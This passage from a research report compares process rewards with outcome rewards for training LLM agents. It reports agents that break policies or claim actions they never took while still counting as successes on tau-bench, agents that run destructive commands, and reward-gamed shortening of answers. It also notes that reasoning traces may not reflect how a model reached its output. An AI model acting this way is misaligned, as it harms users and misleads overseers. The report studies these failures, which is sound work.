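4. The trainer multiplies the attempt's advantage by a weight for each turn. The weights are positive, stay within a set distance of 1 and average 1.

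In a successful attempt with an advantage of +1, a well-supported action might have a weight of 1.3 and a poorly supported one 0.7. In a failed attempt with an advantage of −1, the weights are swapped, so the well-supported action gets −0.7 and the poorly supported one −1.3. TASPO never makes a negative advantage positive. It also adds nothing when all attempts fail or all succeed, because the advantage is then zero.

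Yang and colleagues tested TASPO with models of 1.7, 3 and 7 billion parameters on household tasks in a text-based world (ALFWorld), simulated online shopping (WebShop) and search questions. TASPO and ordinary GRPO had the same number of environment interactions and updates, and each result is the average of three training runs. TASPO did better than GRPO in all nine combinations of model and task, by 10.6 points on average.

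The budgets were not fully equal, because TASPO also used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to extract the guidance. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, worked almost as well (86.0% against 86.3% on ALFWorld with the 3-billion-parameter policy). The experiment is hard to repeat because the published description leaves two important settings blank.

Guidance worked better when it was matched to the attempt. Using the most similar successful attempt as guidance gave 81.1% on ALFWorld, compared with 76.9% for a generic description of the skill and 74.2% for GRPO. Scoring whole actions also worked better than scoring individual tokens, which gave 79.7%. The step information was valuable here as a correction to the outcome reward, but it was a poor replacement. When the policy learned only to imitate its own guided choices, with no outcome reward, it reached just 28.1%.

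### Larger models and longer tasks

The agent experiments that tried several model sizes give a first indication of whether the gains hold for larger models. The table shows the change, in percentage points, from adding the denser signal to outcome-only training. PPR's baseline is Search-R1.

| Method and task | 1.5 or 1.7 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASPO, household tasks | +27.4 | +12.1 | +11.1 |
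| TASPO, shopping (success rate) | +21.8 | +14.8 | +1.4 |
| TASPO, search questions | +2.4 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| PPR, search questions | not tested | +4.8 | +2.4 |
| Partial credit, travel planning | −0.7 | +0.4 | +1.9 |

The gains from TASPO and PPR are smaller at 7 billion parameters than at 3 billion on every type of task. Little of TASPO's gain on shopping and search remains at the larger size. Its 1.4-point gain on shopping equals fewer than two of the test's 128 tasks.

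Larger models also fail less often, so they have less room to improve. On the household tasks, TASPO removed 45% of GRPO's failures at 1.7 billion parameters, 47% at 3 billion and 53% at 7 billion, so its relative benefit did not shrink as the models grew. On the shopping tasks, it removed about 40% of GRPO's failures with the two smaller models but 6% with the largest.

Task length may explain the difference. The household agent could take up to 50 turns, the shopping agent 15 and the search agent 4. A longer attempt has more steps that can be given the wrong credit, and using a larger model does not remove that problem. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) supports this explanation with a task whose length could be varied. The advantage of the paper's denser reward over the outcome reward grew as the task got longer. The three TASPO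 tasks differ in many other ways, however, so the effect of length is still a hypothesis.

The last row of the table comes from *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which trained agents to plan trips within a budget and other constraints. Its denser reward gave partial credit for each constraint the final plan met but did not score the steps. This addresses the lack of signal when every attempt fails, but not the problem of uniform credit. The denser reward had a small effect at every model size, and differences of up to two points could easily be chance on a test of 1,000 trips. By contrast, increasing model size from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters raised success by 27 points or more under either reward.

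Wu and colleagues also found that changing the training tasks can help when all of an agent's attempts at a task fail. A 3-billion-parameter agent trained only on hard trips, where successes were rare, planned 25.9% of test trips successfully. One trained on a mix of easy, medium and hard trips, with the same total number of trips, reached 49.9%.

Not every hybrid reward improves accuracy, even among small models. In four of six settings, Lee and colleagues' gene-disease agent classified more cases correctly with the hybrid reward than with the outcome reward. If the two rewards were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the hybrid reward would occur by chance about a third of the time.

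None of the agents in the table had more than 7 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues list the behaviour of much larger models as an open question. The evidence from models above 30 billion parameters is indirect. Uesato and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model solved only short school problems, and neither DeepSeek nor MiniMax compares accuracy with and without step scores in its account of training. We therefore don't know whether step scores still improve accuracy at that size. Long tasks such as those in ALFWorld are the most promising place to look for a gain.

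## Whether process rewards make agents cheaper to train and run

Step scores no longer have to be expensive, and training with them often takes fewer attempts. It is less clear whether training takes less computing power, because the main experiments count attempts or training steps and leave out the computing power used to run the model that scores the agent's steps. Developers can make the finished agent cheaper to run by penalising tokens and tool calls, but too high a penalty teaches it to skip work that was worth doing.

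### Step scores without step labels

PRIME, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, introduced, scores every token using a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right. The idea comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). The reward model is itself a language model, and an attempt's score compares the probability it gives the text with the probability from a reference model:

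r(attempt) = β × log(π_RM(attempt) ÷ π_ref(attempt))

Training raises this score for right attempts and lowers it for wrong ones. A language model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, so the logarithm splits the score into a sum with one term per token:

r(token) = β × log(π_RM(token | earlier text) ÷ π_ref(token | earlier text))

Cui and colleagues set β to 0.05. If the reward model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the token's reward is +0.035. If the reward model gives it 0.1 and the reference model still gives it 0.3, the reward is −0.055.

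Splitting a total into parts doesn't guarantee that the parts are right. But the reward model scores each token from the earlier text alone, so an opening gets the same score whether the attempt later succeeds or fails. The running total can fit both outcomes only by acting as a forecast of success. A token's reward is then the change in that forecast, which resembles the form of step reward that Jia and colleagues proved safe when the forecasts are exact.

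PRIME needs only the right-or-wrong labels that training already collects, so it can keep updating its reward model on the policy's latest attempts. Cui and colleagues estimate that scoring steps by their continuations would take about ten times as many attempts. In their experiments, a fixed reward model became less accurate as the policy changed, while one they kept updating improved. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the log-ratio to the actions of multi-turn agents. It describes PRIME as limited to tasks with right-or-wrong outcomes, and instead trains its reward model on pairs of attempts at the same task, labeled only by which attempt did better.

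The method in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, from May 2026, also needs no final answers. It places a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and reads off a language model's probability for each sign. Suppose the probabilities of a plus after three successive steps are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The plausibility that the first error is in step three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. For step two it is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, for step one 0.10, and for no error 0.22. The method scores several solutions together, because language models are more reliable when they can compare solutions, and then trains a process reward model to pick the most plausible positions for the first error.

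Training this model took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 processors and required no human labels, while a supervised model trained on the human labels in PRM800K took 4.25 hours. The two models did about equally well at choosing the best of eight answers (60.1% and 60.0% correct). When used as a training reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the unsupervised model's scores led to accuracy about four points higher than a check of the final answer did. But the scorer has 14 billion parameters, roughly nine times as many as the policy, and the developer has to run it on every attempt. It also learned from a language model's own judgments, so it probably shares some of that model's errors.

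*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, from June 2026, proposes a step score for agents that requires no new training. If training penalises drift from a reference model with strength β, the ideal policy multiplies that model's probability for each action by e^(A/β), where A is the action's advantage. Solving for A gives what the paper calls the progress advantage:

A(s, a) = β × log(π_trained(a | s) ÷ π_ref(a | s))

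Here, s is the agent's situation and a is its action. Anyone with copies of the model from before and after reinforcement learning can calculate this. The formula looks like PRIME's, but reading the log-ratio as a reward is valid only if what follows an action is predictable, and a tool's or user's reply is not. The formula still holds when the log-ratio is read as an advantage, because an advantage already averages over the possible replies.

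The signal is exact only for a perfectly trained policy, and the reference model must be neither too similar to the trained model nor too different. Intermediate versions of the model would suit best, but few developers release them. The paper uses the signal to choose among finished attempts, predict failure and find the step where a team of agents went wrong. It does not use the signal as a training reward, so the results support its use for efficient scoring but provide little evidence about whether it makes training more efficient.

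### Fewer attempts, but another model to run

PRIME reached the same training reward as outcome-only training in 40% of the training steps, which Cui and colleagues call a 2.5-fold gain in sample efficiency. The comparison used a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics and programming with RLOO, a relative of GRPO. On new problems, PRIME averaged 36.8% across seven tests after 80 steps, while outcome-only training took 240 steps to reach 36.9%. PRIME's lead after 240 steps was smaller with GRPO (1.7 points) than with RLOO (4.1 points).

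This gain is in the number of training steps. Outcome-only training needed only a program to check the answers, while PRIME also has to run the reference model and both run and update a reward model as large as the policy. PRIME therefore saves computing power only if each of its steps uses less than 2.5 times as much as an outcome-only step.

PROGRS, the method in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, reduces the number of attempts per problem. Step scorers often give high scores to fluent solutions that end in a wrong answer. PROGRS therefore subtracts the average process score of a group's wrong attempts from each one's score. In one example, a tidy but wrong solution scored 0.736 and the average was 0.643, so its bonus was only 0.093. The scores still rank the wrong attempts, but the average bonus across them is zero.

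A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by PROGRS with four attempts per problem solved 74.1% of MATH-500. DAPO, an outcome-only variant of GRPO, reached 69.7% with 16 attempts. PROGRS was also ahead on four of the other five test sets. Its advantage was weaker with a 7-billion-parameter model, where one DAPO run beat four-attempt PROGRS on all six sets. Eight-attempt PROGRS beat that run on three sets and lost on the other three.

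The paper acknowledges that its comparison doesn't fully count the resources the scorer uses, and that training can take substantially more resources than with outcomes alone. The scorer has 7 billion parameters. If arithmetic grows in proportion to parameters, scoring four attempts takes about as much arithmetic as having the 1.5-billion-parameter policy write 19, which is more than the 12 attempts saved. But avoiding an attempt also avoids training the policy on it, and writing is slower than scoring because tokens come one at a time. Only measuring time or computing power would show whether the scorer reduces the total.

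A smaller scorer would change this calculation. In robotics, Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, trained a classifier to distinguish what happened in past successes from what happened in past failures. Their reward for taking action a in situation s is

r(s, a) = outcome reward + λ × clip(log(frequency of (s, a) in successes ÷ frequency in failures))

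The weight λ scales the second term, and "clip" keeps the logarithm within fixed limits. An action three times as frequent in successes as in failures gets a bonus of 1.10λ, if the logarithm is within those limits. The classifier estimates the ratio because a robot almost never meets the same situation twice.

Tsao and colleagues proved that, if actions have predictable effects, any policy that maximises this reward also maximises the success rate. In simulation, a 3.3-billion-parameter robot model needed about half as many steps in the environment to reach 90% success on four tasks. On a real robot arm, their method exceeded 80% success on three tasks, while outcome rewards alone produced no improvement on two of them. Needing fewer steps saves time and wear on a real robot, where a person also had to judge every attempt. Tsao and colleagues suggest applying the method to language models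 but have not tried it, and the result of a web search or a user's reply is harder to predict than the movement of a drawer.

### Why agents make too many calls

Better training signals do not necessarily reduce the compute needed to run the finished agent. PROGRS with eight attempts wrote longer solutions than DAPO with 16 on four of the six test sets and shorter ones on the other two. Some process rewards directly encourage extra work. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) warns that rewarding an agent for covering the calls in a reference solution favours verbosity, since each extra call is another chance of a match. Outcome rewards have a milder version of this problem because they do not penalise extra calls.

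In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 221 attempts by two Qwen3.5 models (9 and 27 billion parameters) at GAIA, a set of long tasks that require tools. They classified 68% of all tool calls as removable, meaning the agent could have skipped or merged them without losing evidence for its answer. Each such call costs more than its own fee, because its result stays in the agent's context and the model processes it again on every later turn.

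An agent probably could not safely leave out the full 68%. Ye and colleagues count re-checking a confirmed result as a call that adds nothing, but the agent could not know when it made the call that the check would find no error.

### Setting the price of a call

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for success and loses 0.05 for each call. It can finish a job with an 80% chance of success, or make one more call to check its work, which raises the chance to 84%. The check adds 0.04 to the expected reward from success but incurs a penalty of 0.05, so the agent learns to skip it, and failures rise from 16% to 20% of jobs. The penalty treats one call as worth five percentage points of success. If a call costs one cent and a failure costs ten dollars, the penalty should be 0.001.

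Under GRPO, even a correctly sized penalty on the check can train the agent to skip it. In about 20% of groups with four checked and four unchecked attempts, all eight succeed. The rewards in these groups differ only by the penalty, and GRPO cancels its size just as it cancels a small weight on step scores. The checked attempts get an advantage of −1 and the others +1, whether the penalty is 0.05 or 0.001. At the lower penalty, averaged over all groups, this pressure against the check is about four times as strong as the pressure for it from groups with mixed results.

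Fang and Sun (2026), in *AdaTIR*, call the problem sign reversal, because training discourages correct attempts that used more tools than other attempts in their group. AdaTIR calculates separate advantages for correctness and for the number of tool calls, and caps the tool-call advantage relative to the correctness advantage. It penalises tool calls only in correct attempts, and only on tasks where fewer than 80% of the group's attempts fail.

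Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, adjust the penalty more gradually. Their method, EAPO, forbids tools in at least two of every 16 attempts, which shows whether the model could have managed without them. It then multiplies the reward by

d + (1 − d) × e^(−β × extra calls)

Here d is the share of the group's attempts that failed, β sets the strength of the penalty, and extra calls are those beyond the fewest used in any correct attempt. If a given number of extra calls would halve the reward when no attempts fail, the same number would reduce it by 45% when a tenth of attempts fail and by 5% when nine-tenths fail.

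The table compares both methods with ordinary GRPO on 7-billion-parameter models. The last row gives F1 scores, which allow partial credit.

| Method and test | Calls per question, GRPO | Calls per question, with penalty | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaTIR, GSM8K | 0.83 | 0.02 | 91.0% | 92.8% |
| AdaTIR, AMC 2023 | 1.44 | 1.02 | 74.7% | 72.3% |
| AdaTIR, AIME 2024 | 2.02 | 1.45 | 33.8% | 37.1% |
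| EAPO, five mathematics sets | 0.96 | 0.99 | 60.2% | 63.5% |
| EAPO, four search sets | 2.87 | 2.08 | 46.8 | 51.6 |

Tool calls fell most on easy word problems, where the model hardly needed its tools. EAPO reduced tool calls on search questions but not on mathematics. It also changes how strongly training adjusts individual tokens, so the penalty may not explain its gains in accuracy.

Both papers criticise OTC, an earlier method whose penalty ignores difficulty. Fang and Sun report that OTC halved a small model's calls on the 2025 AIME while its accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%. That drop is only one of the competition's 30 problems, so the case against uniform penalties rests more on the papers' reasoning than on this result.

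A penalty also needs a baseline for how many calls a task should take. *LightSearcher* (2025) uses the fewest calls that have so far produced a correct answer to the question, so one lucky answer without a search would set the baseline to zero. *Synthesize and Reward* allows for exploration by setting a budget above the number of calls in the reference solution, such as six calls when the reference has four. Before training starts, Ye and colleagues have a judge model reduce a successful attempt to its essential steps, and the number of those steps becomes the task's fixed budget.

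CARE-PO then multiplies the value of the result by an efficiency factor between 0.5 and 1.5. A failed attempt can earn some credit for the evidence it gathered, but never as much as a successful one. The check in the earlier example may still not be worth making. On a task with a budget of ten calls, an eleventh lowers the factor from 1 to about 0.95 at the default setting, and 0.84 × 0.95 is 0.798, still just under 0.80. The check would be worth making if it found evidence on the task's checklist, because CARE-PO also penalizes missing evidence.

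Users can set a CARE-PO model to low or high effort in the prompt. In five of the six combinations of model size (4, 9 or 27 billion parameters) and effort setting, the trained model succeeded more often on GAIA than the untrained model and made fewer calls. In the sixth, it succeeded equally often with 58.6% fewer calls. On four other sets of questions, the models made roughly a quarter to a half as many calls at low effort. The smallest and largest models succeeded as often or more often, but the 9-billion-parameter model succeeded less often. When Ye and colleagues trained the largest model with a conventional efficiency reward, it drifted towards making no calls.

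An agent that makes fewer tool calls can still spend more on tokens. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that the strongest agents made fewer calls, over 70% of which succeeded, but wrote more reasoning before each one. Whether such agents are cheaper to run depends on the relative prices of calls and tokens.

### Penalising length

Token penalties involve the same trade-off. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a test in which a 1-billion-parameter Llama model earned 1 point for each right answer and lost 0.005 for each token. Over 50 training steps, the average GSM8K solution shrank from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. The average reward still rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, because using 49 fewer tokens added 0.245, while the lower accuracy subtracted only 0.183.

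*Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes gentler length penalties. Some are more lenient on long responses, which hard questions may need, and others change with the model's current accuracy. Another method rewards the model for meeting a length the user specifies.

Token counts don't measure how easily a person can follow a trace, which could improve if the agent cuts repetition but would get worse if it cuts intermediate steps. Anwar and colleagues tested a length penalty that lowered their rating of traces, but the rating combines readability with completeness, so it can't isolate the effect on readability. A model that omits steps from its trace may still carry them out internally, in which case the developer saves tokens but loses part of the record of how the agent reached its answer.

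## Whether agents trained this way follow the procedures their users require

Some organisations can use an agent only if it works in a prescribed way. A bank wants a caller to pass an identity check before its staff discuss an account. A company that phones customers has to call only during business hours and stop calling anyone who asks it to.

Breaking such rules may not affect the result that training measures, or may even improve it. An agent that phones at midnight might settle a billing dispute a day sooner. If the outcome reward depends only on whether the agent settled the dispute, GRPO reinforces the midnight call along with everything else in the attempt.

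*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) measures how often agents succeed while breaking the rules on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop under written policies. GPT-5 judged the full transcripts of three models from 2025, marking a success as corrupt if the agent broke or misstated a policy, gave false data, claimed to have done something it had not done, ignored the customer's stated wishes or left a question unanswered.

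Depending on the model and the domain, 27% to 78% of the successes were corrupt. In the shop domain, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded in 68% of attempts and Kimi-K2-Thinking in 61%. Excluding corrupt successes lowered these rates to 16% and 27%, which reversed the ranking. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain by hand and confirmed about 94% of them. Their standard is strict, since one unanswered question counts as much as a forbidden refund. They did not compare training methods, so their results show that task success is a poor measure of compliance, but they do not show that outcome rewards caused the violations.

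### Grading the evidence that a gene causes a disease

Lee and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained the same models with and without a process reward, then checked whether the models followed the procedure. In their gene-disease task, the supervisor reads only the abstracts of the relevant articles before sending one batch of calls to its six specialist sub-agents, which read the full texts. The supervisor then picks one of five grades, from "Definitive" to "No Known Disease Relationship".

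The hybrid reward gives equal weight to the grade and to how well the calls match ClinGen's expert records. The 220 test cases came from expert panels whose work was not in the training data. The table shows the results for the multi-agent system.

| Model size (parameters) | Training | Correct final grade | Exactly the right calls | F1 for calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | None | 31.4% | 18.6% | 0.467 |
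| 1.7 billion | Outcome reward | 78.6% | 11.4% | 0.383 |
| 1.7 billion | Hybrid reward | 75.0% | 39.5% | 0.485 |
| 4 billion | None | 19.5% | 10.5% | 0.504 |
| 4 billion | Outcome reward | 73.2% | 8.2% | 0.479 |
| 4 billion | Hybrid reward | 73.2% | 45.5% | 0.588 |
| 8 billion | None | 21.8% | 13.2% | 0.436 |
| 8 billion | Outcome reward | 70.5% | 12.7% | 0.426 |
| 8 billion | Hybrid reward | 71.8% | 45.9% | 0.611 |

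At 4 billion parameters, each reward produced 161 correct grades. But the supervisor trained on outcomes made exactly the right calls in only 18 cases, compared with 100 for the one trained on the hybrid reward. That difference is far too large to be due to chance. At all three sizes, outcome training also left the supervisor slightly worse at choosing calls than before training.

The F1 scores improved much less than the share of exact matches. This may be because Lee and colleagues cubed the F1 score in the reward, which makes an exact match worth far more than a near miss. Even with the hybrid reward, more than half the cases had at least one missing or extra call.

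The process reward had no clear effect on the accuracy of the grades. Lee and colleagues compared rewards at three model sizes, each with sub-agents and as a single agent. The hybrid reward gave higher accuracy in four of the six comparisons, by 1, 1, 3 and 7 cases out of 220, the same accuracy in one, and lower accuracy in one, by 8 cases (75.0% against 78.6%). An accuracy of 75% on 220 cases has a standard error of about 6 cases, so most of these margins are close to sampling error.

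The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of 75.0% for the 4-billion-parameter system with the hybrid reward, but the main results table gives 73.2%. The higher figure matches a version in which Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned the sub-agents on examples written by a larger model.

It is also unclear how much the grades depend on the evidence. Lee and colleagues do not report how common each grade is, or how accurate a system would be if it always gave the most common one. Outcome training more than doubled the accuracy of the grades while the choice of calls got worse, so part of the gain may come from the supervisor learning which grades are common.

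A clinician auditing the system would read its record of the evidence as well as its grade. With the hybrid reward, the 4-billion-parameter system's record matched the experts' exactly in 64 of the 220 cases, compared with 10 under the outcome reward. The system therefore often gave the right grade with an incomplete or mistaken record. One reason may be that the supervisor was trained only on correct findings, and so was not trained to handle the mistakes sub-agents make in real use.

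Lee and colleagues support their claim that the multi-agent system is more interpretable than a single agent by comparing how the two handled an article on Lowe syndrome, a rare disease that affects the eyes, brain and kidneys. The article describes zebrafish without a working copy of the gene linked to the disease, and a "rescue" experiment in which restoring the gene repaired the defects. In its reasoning, the single agent wrote that the paper mentioned rescue experiments, then that the abstract did not, and it left them out of its record. The multi-agent supervisor called the rescue specialist and recorded both kinds of evidence. Both systems gave the correct grade, so a reward based only on the outcome would have been the same for each.

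But this is one chosen example, and across the whole test set the single agent did better. At 4 billion parameters with the hybrid reward, it got the grade right in 78.6% of cases and the evidence record right in 38.2%, compared with 73.2% and 29.1% for the multi-agent system. The argument that the multi-agent system is interpretable is based on the format of its output. Lee and colleagues did not test whether clinicians could find errors in it more easily, and a well-organised record may not reflect the model's real reasons.

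### Rules for an agent that makes phone calls

In the gene-disease task, the procedure is meant to lead to the right grade, but *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) studies rules that an agent can break without affecting its success. Li works at Pine AI, whose assistant phones companies and deals with customer service for its users. Such an agent should not keep calling someone who does not answer, call outside business hours or skip a bank's required authentication.

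A program can easily detect a call made outside business hours, but it cannot easily tell whether a call brought a dispute closer to resolution. Li and Shi therefore leave the outcome reward to drive the task and mainly use step scores to penalise forbidden actions:

1. For each action, a program checks the rules against the action and the situation just before it.
2. If the action breaks a rule, its tokens receive a penalty. If it meets an obligation, such as completing the authentication, its tokens receive a credit.
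3. The trainer normalises the step scores and the outcome rewards separately before combining them, so that a rare penalty still has an effect.
4. A few scripted demonstrations show the agent how to comply. Once it does so reliably, the trainer phases out the step scores.

A program can also catch a skipped step, such as authentication, by penalising the agent for going ahead without it. The program then does not have to decide when the agent should have authenticated.

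Li and Shi tested the method on simulated customer-service and system-administration tasks, not live calls. The tasks had comparable rules, such as checking a precondition before acting and not repeating a request that has just been refused. Agents trained on outcomes alone solved the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every attempt. Agents trained with the step scores followed every rule in almost all attempts, and their success rate remained high. The result held for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

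A more realistic test used TerminalBench, where agents run real commands on a sandboxed computer. The penalties were for destructive commands, such as deleting a whole directory or database. Over five training runs, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.66 violations per attempt when trained with the step scores and 3.71 when trained with the outcome reward alone. The model trained with step scores also took about 13 productive actions per attempt instead of 4, so it did not avoid violations by doing less.

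The agents succeeded in only 9.7% of attempts with the step scores and 12.2% without them, a difference well within the variation between runs. Step scores can make a weak agent less destructive, but Li and Shi acknowledge that they still need to test the method on an agent that usually succeeds.

### Why penalties are not enough

An agent can avoid every penalty by doing nothing, which Li and Shi call the inaction trap. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems using only a penalty for failed proof steps, and its success rate fell to almost zero in all three runs. Adding a credit for progress fixed this in one of the three runs.

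The danger is greatest early in training, when every attempt in a group may fail. The penalties then determine the whole update and favour the attempts that did the least. The credits counter this by rewarding correct actions.

But step credits can reinforce only what the agent already does at least occasionally. In another test, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before changing a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but changed nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even when its instructions included the rule. Outcome rewards and step credits both failed completely, but after a single demonstration was added, the agent succeeded on every new task. A phone agent could face the same problem with a bank's unfamiliar authentication procedure.

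Li and Shi also tried replacing the rule program with a judge that used the same model as the agent. In a customer-service task, the agent averaged 0.38 violations per attempt when trained with the rules and 0.94 when trained with the judge. When they compared the judge with the rule program, the judge caught every violation, but about 6% of the violations it reported were false. The rule-trained agent's results varied widely across its three runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

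### How many interactions training needs

A phone agent that learns on the job needs a real call for each attempt, so a method that takes thousands of attempts may be unusable. Li and Shi's evidence of faster learning comes from a different use of step scores, rewarding the agent for progress that a program can verify.

With these credits, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 90% success on theorems after 4.4 rounds of training, compared with 7.0 without them. Every run with the credits completed training, while one of the five without them collapsed. On a chain of file-handling tasks, 65% of the updates under the outcome reward contributed nothing because every attempt in the group had failed. With the credits, that share was 8%.

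The credits had no effect on software repair, where a 30-billion-parameter model made 156 attempts without passing any of the tests that measured progress. An earlier trial on theorems showed a 2.4-fold speed-up, but the result reversed when Li and Shi repeated the run, so they relied on the five-run comparison. These experiments do not show how many phone calls the method would save, or whether penalising violations speeds up learning.

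### Asking enough questions before treating a patient

In medicine, the required procedure may be to gather enough evidence before acting, and how much is enough depends on the patient. Murphy and Saenz trained a 4-billion-parameter medical model on simulated cases of this kind (*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, 2026). The agent starts with an incomplete description of a patient, asks about individual findings and then chooses an action. The reward is the value of the action for that patient's hidden condition, minus 0.03 for each question. For example, an agent that asks three questions and then chooses an action worth 0.90 earns 0.81.

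Because Murphy and Saenz built the simulator, they could calculate the best possible procedure. For cases of chest or abdominal pain, it takes 3.9 questions on average, while the untrained model asked 2.5. Training on this reward with GRPO reduced the model's average to 1.8 questions, even though its average reward rose from 0.251 to 0.285. In one emergency, the trained model most often asked a single question and admitted the patient, for a reward of 0.17. The best procedure was to ask four questions and choose emergency treatment, for a reward of 0.83.

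Murphy and Saenz then added a credit for questions that reduce uncertainty about the patient's condition:

credit = λ × (uncertainty before the answer − uncertainty after it)

The measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is 0 when the condition is certain. If there are two possible conditions and an answer raises the probability of one from 50% to 90%, entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33. With λ at 0.1, the credit is 0.037, just enough to offset the penalty for asking the question. With λ at 0.03, the credit is only 0.011, so the agent has a reason to skip the question unless the answer is likely to improve its decision.

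On the chest and abdominal cases, with λ at 0.2, the credit raised the average reward to 0.313, not counting the credit. The agent still asked an average of only 2.1 questions. The improvement was clearest among the 35 moderate-risk cases. The share of these cases in which at least one of 12 attempts came close to the best possible reward rose from 38% to 67%, averaged over three training runs. The test included only two high-risk cases, too few to show whether the credit makes the agent safer in emergencies.

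The right value of λ also depends on the task. The next table shows one training run at each setting for a task where the agent adjusts the dose of a blood thinner. Under the best procedure for this task, the agent asks roughly 2.8 questions.

| λ | Questions per case | Average reward, without the credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no credit) | 1.40 | −0.012 |
| 0.03 | 1.24 | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | 2.67 | −0.036 |
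| 0.2 | 4.10 | −0.091 |

With the credit set at 0.1, the agent asked close to the right number of questions but earned slightly less than it did without the credit. It lost more by asking the extra questions than it gained from any improvement in its decisions. A developer who checked only the number of questions would have judged this agent nearly ideal.

On a third task, deciding whether to renew a prescription, Murphy and Saenz first trained the model on examples of careful questioning, after which it asked 2.8 questions per case. Reinforcement learning reduced this to 1.3 without the credit and 1.6 with it. The average reward rose from 0.318 to 0.431 without the credit and 0.415 with it, but on the seven high-risk cases it fell from 0.195 to 0.032 and 0.043, respectively. The credit therefore did little to preserve the careful questioning the model had learned.

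### When the procedure is known in advance

A developer can safely reward an agent for following rules that apply whatever the outcome, such as authentication requirements, business hours and limits on repeated contact. An agent that breaks these rules is at fault even if it succeeds. The rules also need to refer to actions that appear in a log.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, developed a formal language for such rules. A rule might require the agent to search before it answers, or to close every file it opens. Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is

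1 − (total weight of broken rules ÷ total weight of all rules)

If the weights of all the rules add up to 10 and an agent breaks rules with a combined weight of 2, it scores 0.8. An auditor can recalculate the score from the log and see which rules the agent broke, without relying on a judge's opinion.

Elkoussy and Perez made this score half of the reward for a 4-billion-parameter model. A quarter depended on the answer and a quarter on how closely the calls matched a reference sequence. On tasks whose structure the model had not met in training, average compliance rose from 0.63 to 0.80 and accuracy from 7.7% to 46.2%. The main comparison is with the untrained model, so it does not show how much of the gain came from rewarding compliance. The tasks were artificial chains of arithmetic in which the agent gets the answer by following the procedure. Following other kinds of rules, such as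 limits on calling hours, would not raise accuracy in the same way.

Elkoussy and Perez also tested larger models without training them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94.4% of answers right but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of its calls. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that models often break the required order by making calls in parallel that the procedure lists one after another. That may be a valid shortcut with harmless arithmetic tools, but sending a payment at the same time as an identity check would not be. The log looks much the same in both cases, so whoever writes the rule has to know why the order matters.

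Many tasks can be done in several acceptable ways, and rewarding one of them penalises the others. This is a problem even for the gene-disease procedure, because the supervisor decides which sub-agents to call based on abstracts, before any of them has read the full article. If it sends a specialist to check for a rescue experiment and the expert record lists none, the call counts as surplus, even though the check may have been sensible.

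Cao and colleagues found the same problem in the benchmark τ-bench, where some tasks left out legitimate ways of helping the customer. In some of these, a written criterion allowed an alternative that a database check penalised. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that their rules are fixed before the agent starts and cannot yet adapt when a tool returns an unexpected result. Yang and colleagues try to avoid this rigidity in TASPO by telling the model that extracts guidance from successful attempts to include valid alternatives and not to turn one attempt into a mandatory plan.

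Step rules also help less when the hard part is working out what the user wants. On τ-bench's airline tasks, Li and Shi found that generic rules about the order of actions led the agent into the inaction trap, because it could avoid breaking them by never making a risky change. Rules taken from the airline's own policies removed this problem, but training with them never beat outcome-only training on average. Such rules can specify which bookings the agent may change, but not which change the customer wants.

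This is a reason to reward agents for following a few prohibitions and required checks rather than for matching a complete reference sequence of steps. An agent that must authenticate the caller before discussing an account, for example, can still plan the rest of the call. Open-ended work such as research or software repair may have few rules of this kind.

Developers can also enforce rules while the agent works, without training it to follow them. Elkoussy and Perez used their rules to check each call before it ran. When they blocked a forbidden call with a warning but allowed it if the agent repeated it, compliance improved in five of seven models. Ending the run after three violations of the same rule was the worst of the three settings for four of the models, because they had no chance to recover.

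A check on individual calls can still miss a required step that the agent never attempts. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) therefore turns a company's policy into a map of the whole workflow. After each message from the customer, a verifier compares the conversation with the map and tells the agent which step comes next. This lets the company change a rule without retraining the agent. Enforcing a rule by stopping the agent partway can leave a transaction half finished, so the company has to decide for each rule whether to block the action, warn the agent, undo earlier steps or pass the case to a person.

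## Whether the resulting reasoning shows what the agent is doing

A log can show whether an agent followed a procedure, but an overseer who wants to know why it acted as it did usually reads its reasoning trace. Advocates of process rewards hope that scoring steps will make the trace better evidence of those reasons. Step scores can reduce the number of wrong steps, but a trace with fewer wrong steps isn't necessarily faithful or monitorable, because a model can write a clear and correct argument that had little influence on its output.

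### Correct steps and faithful steps

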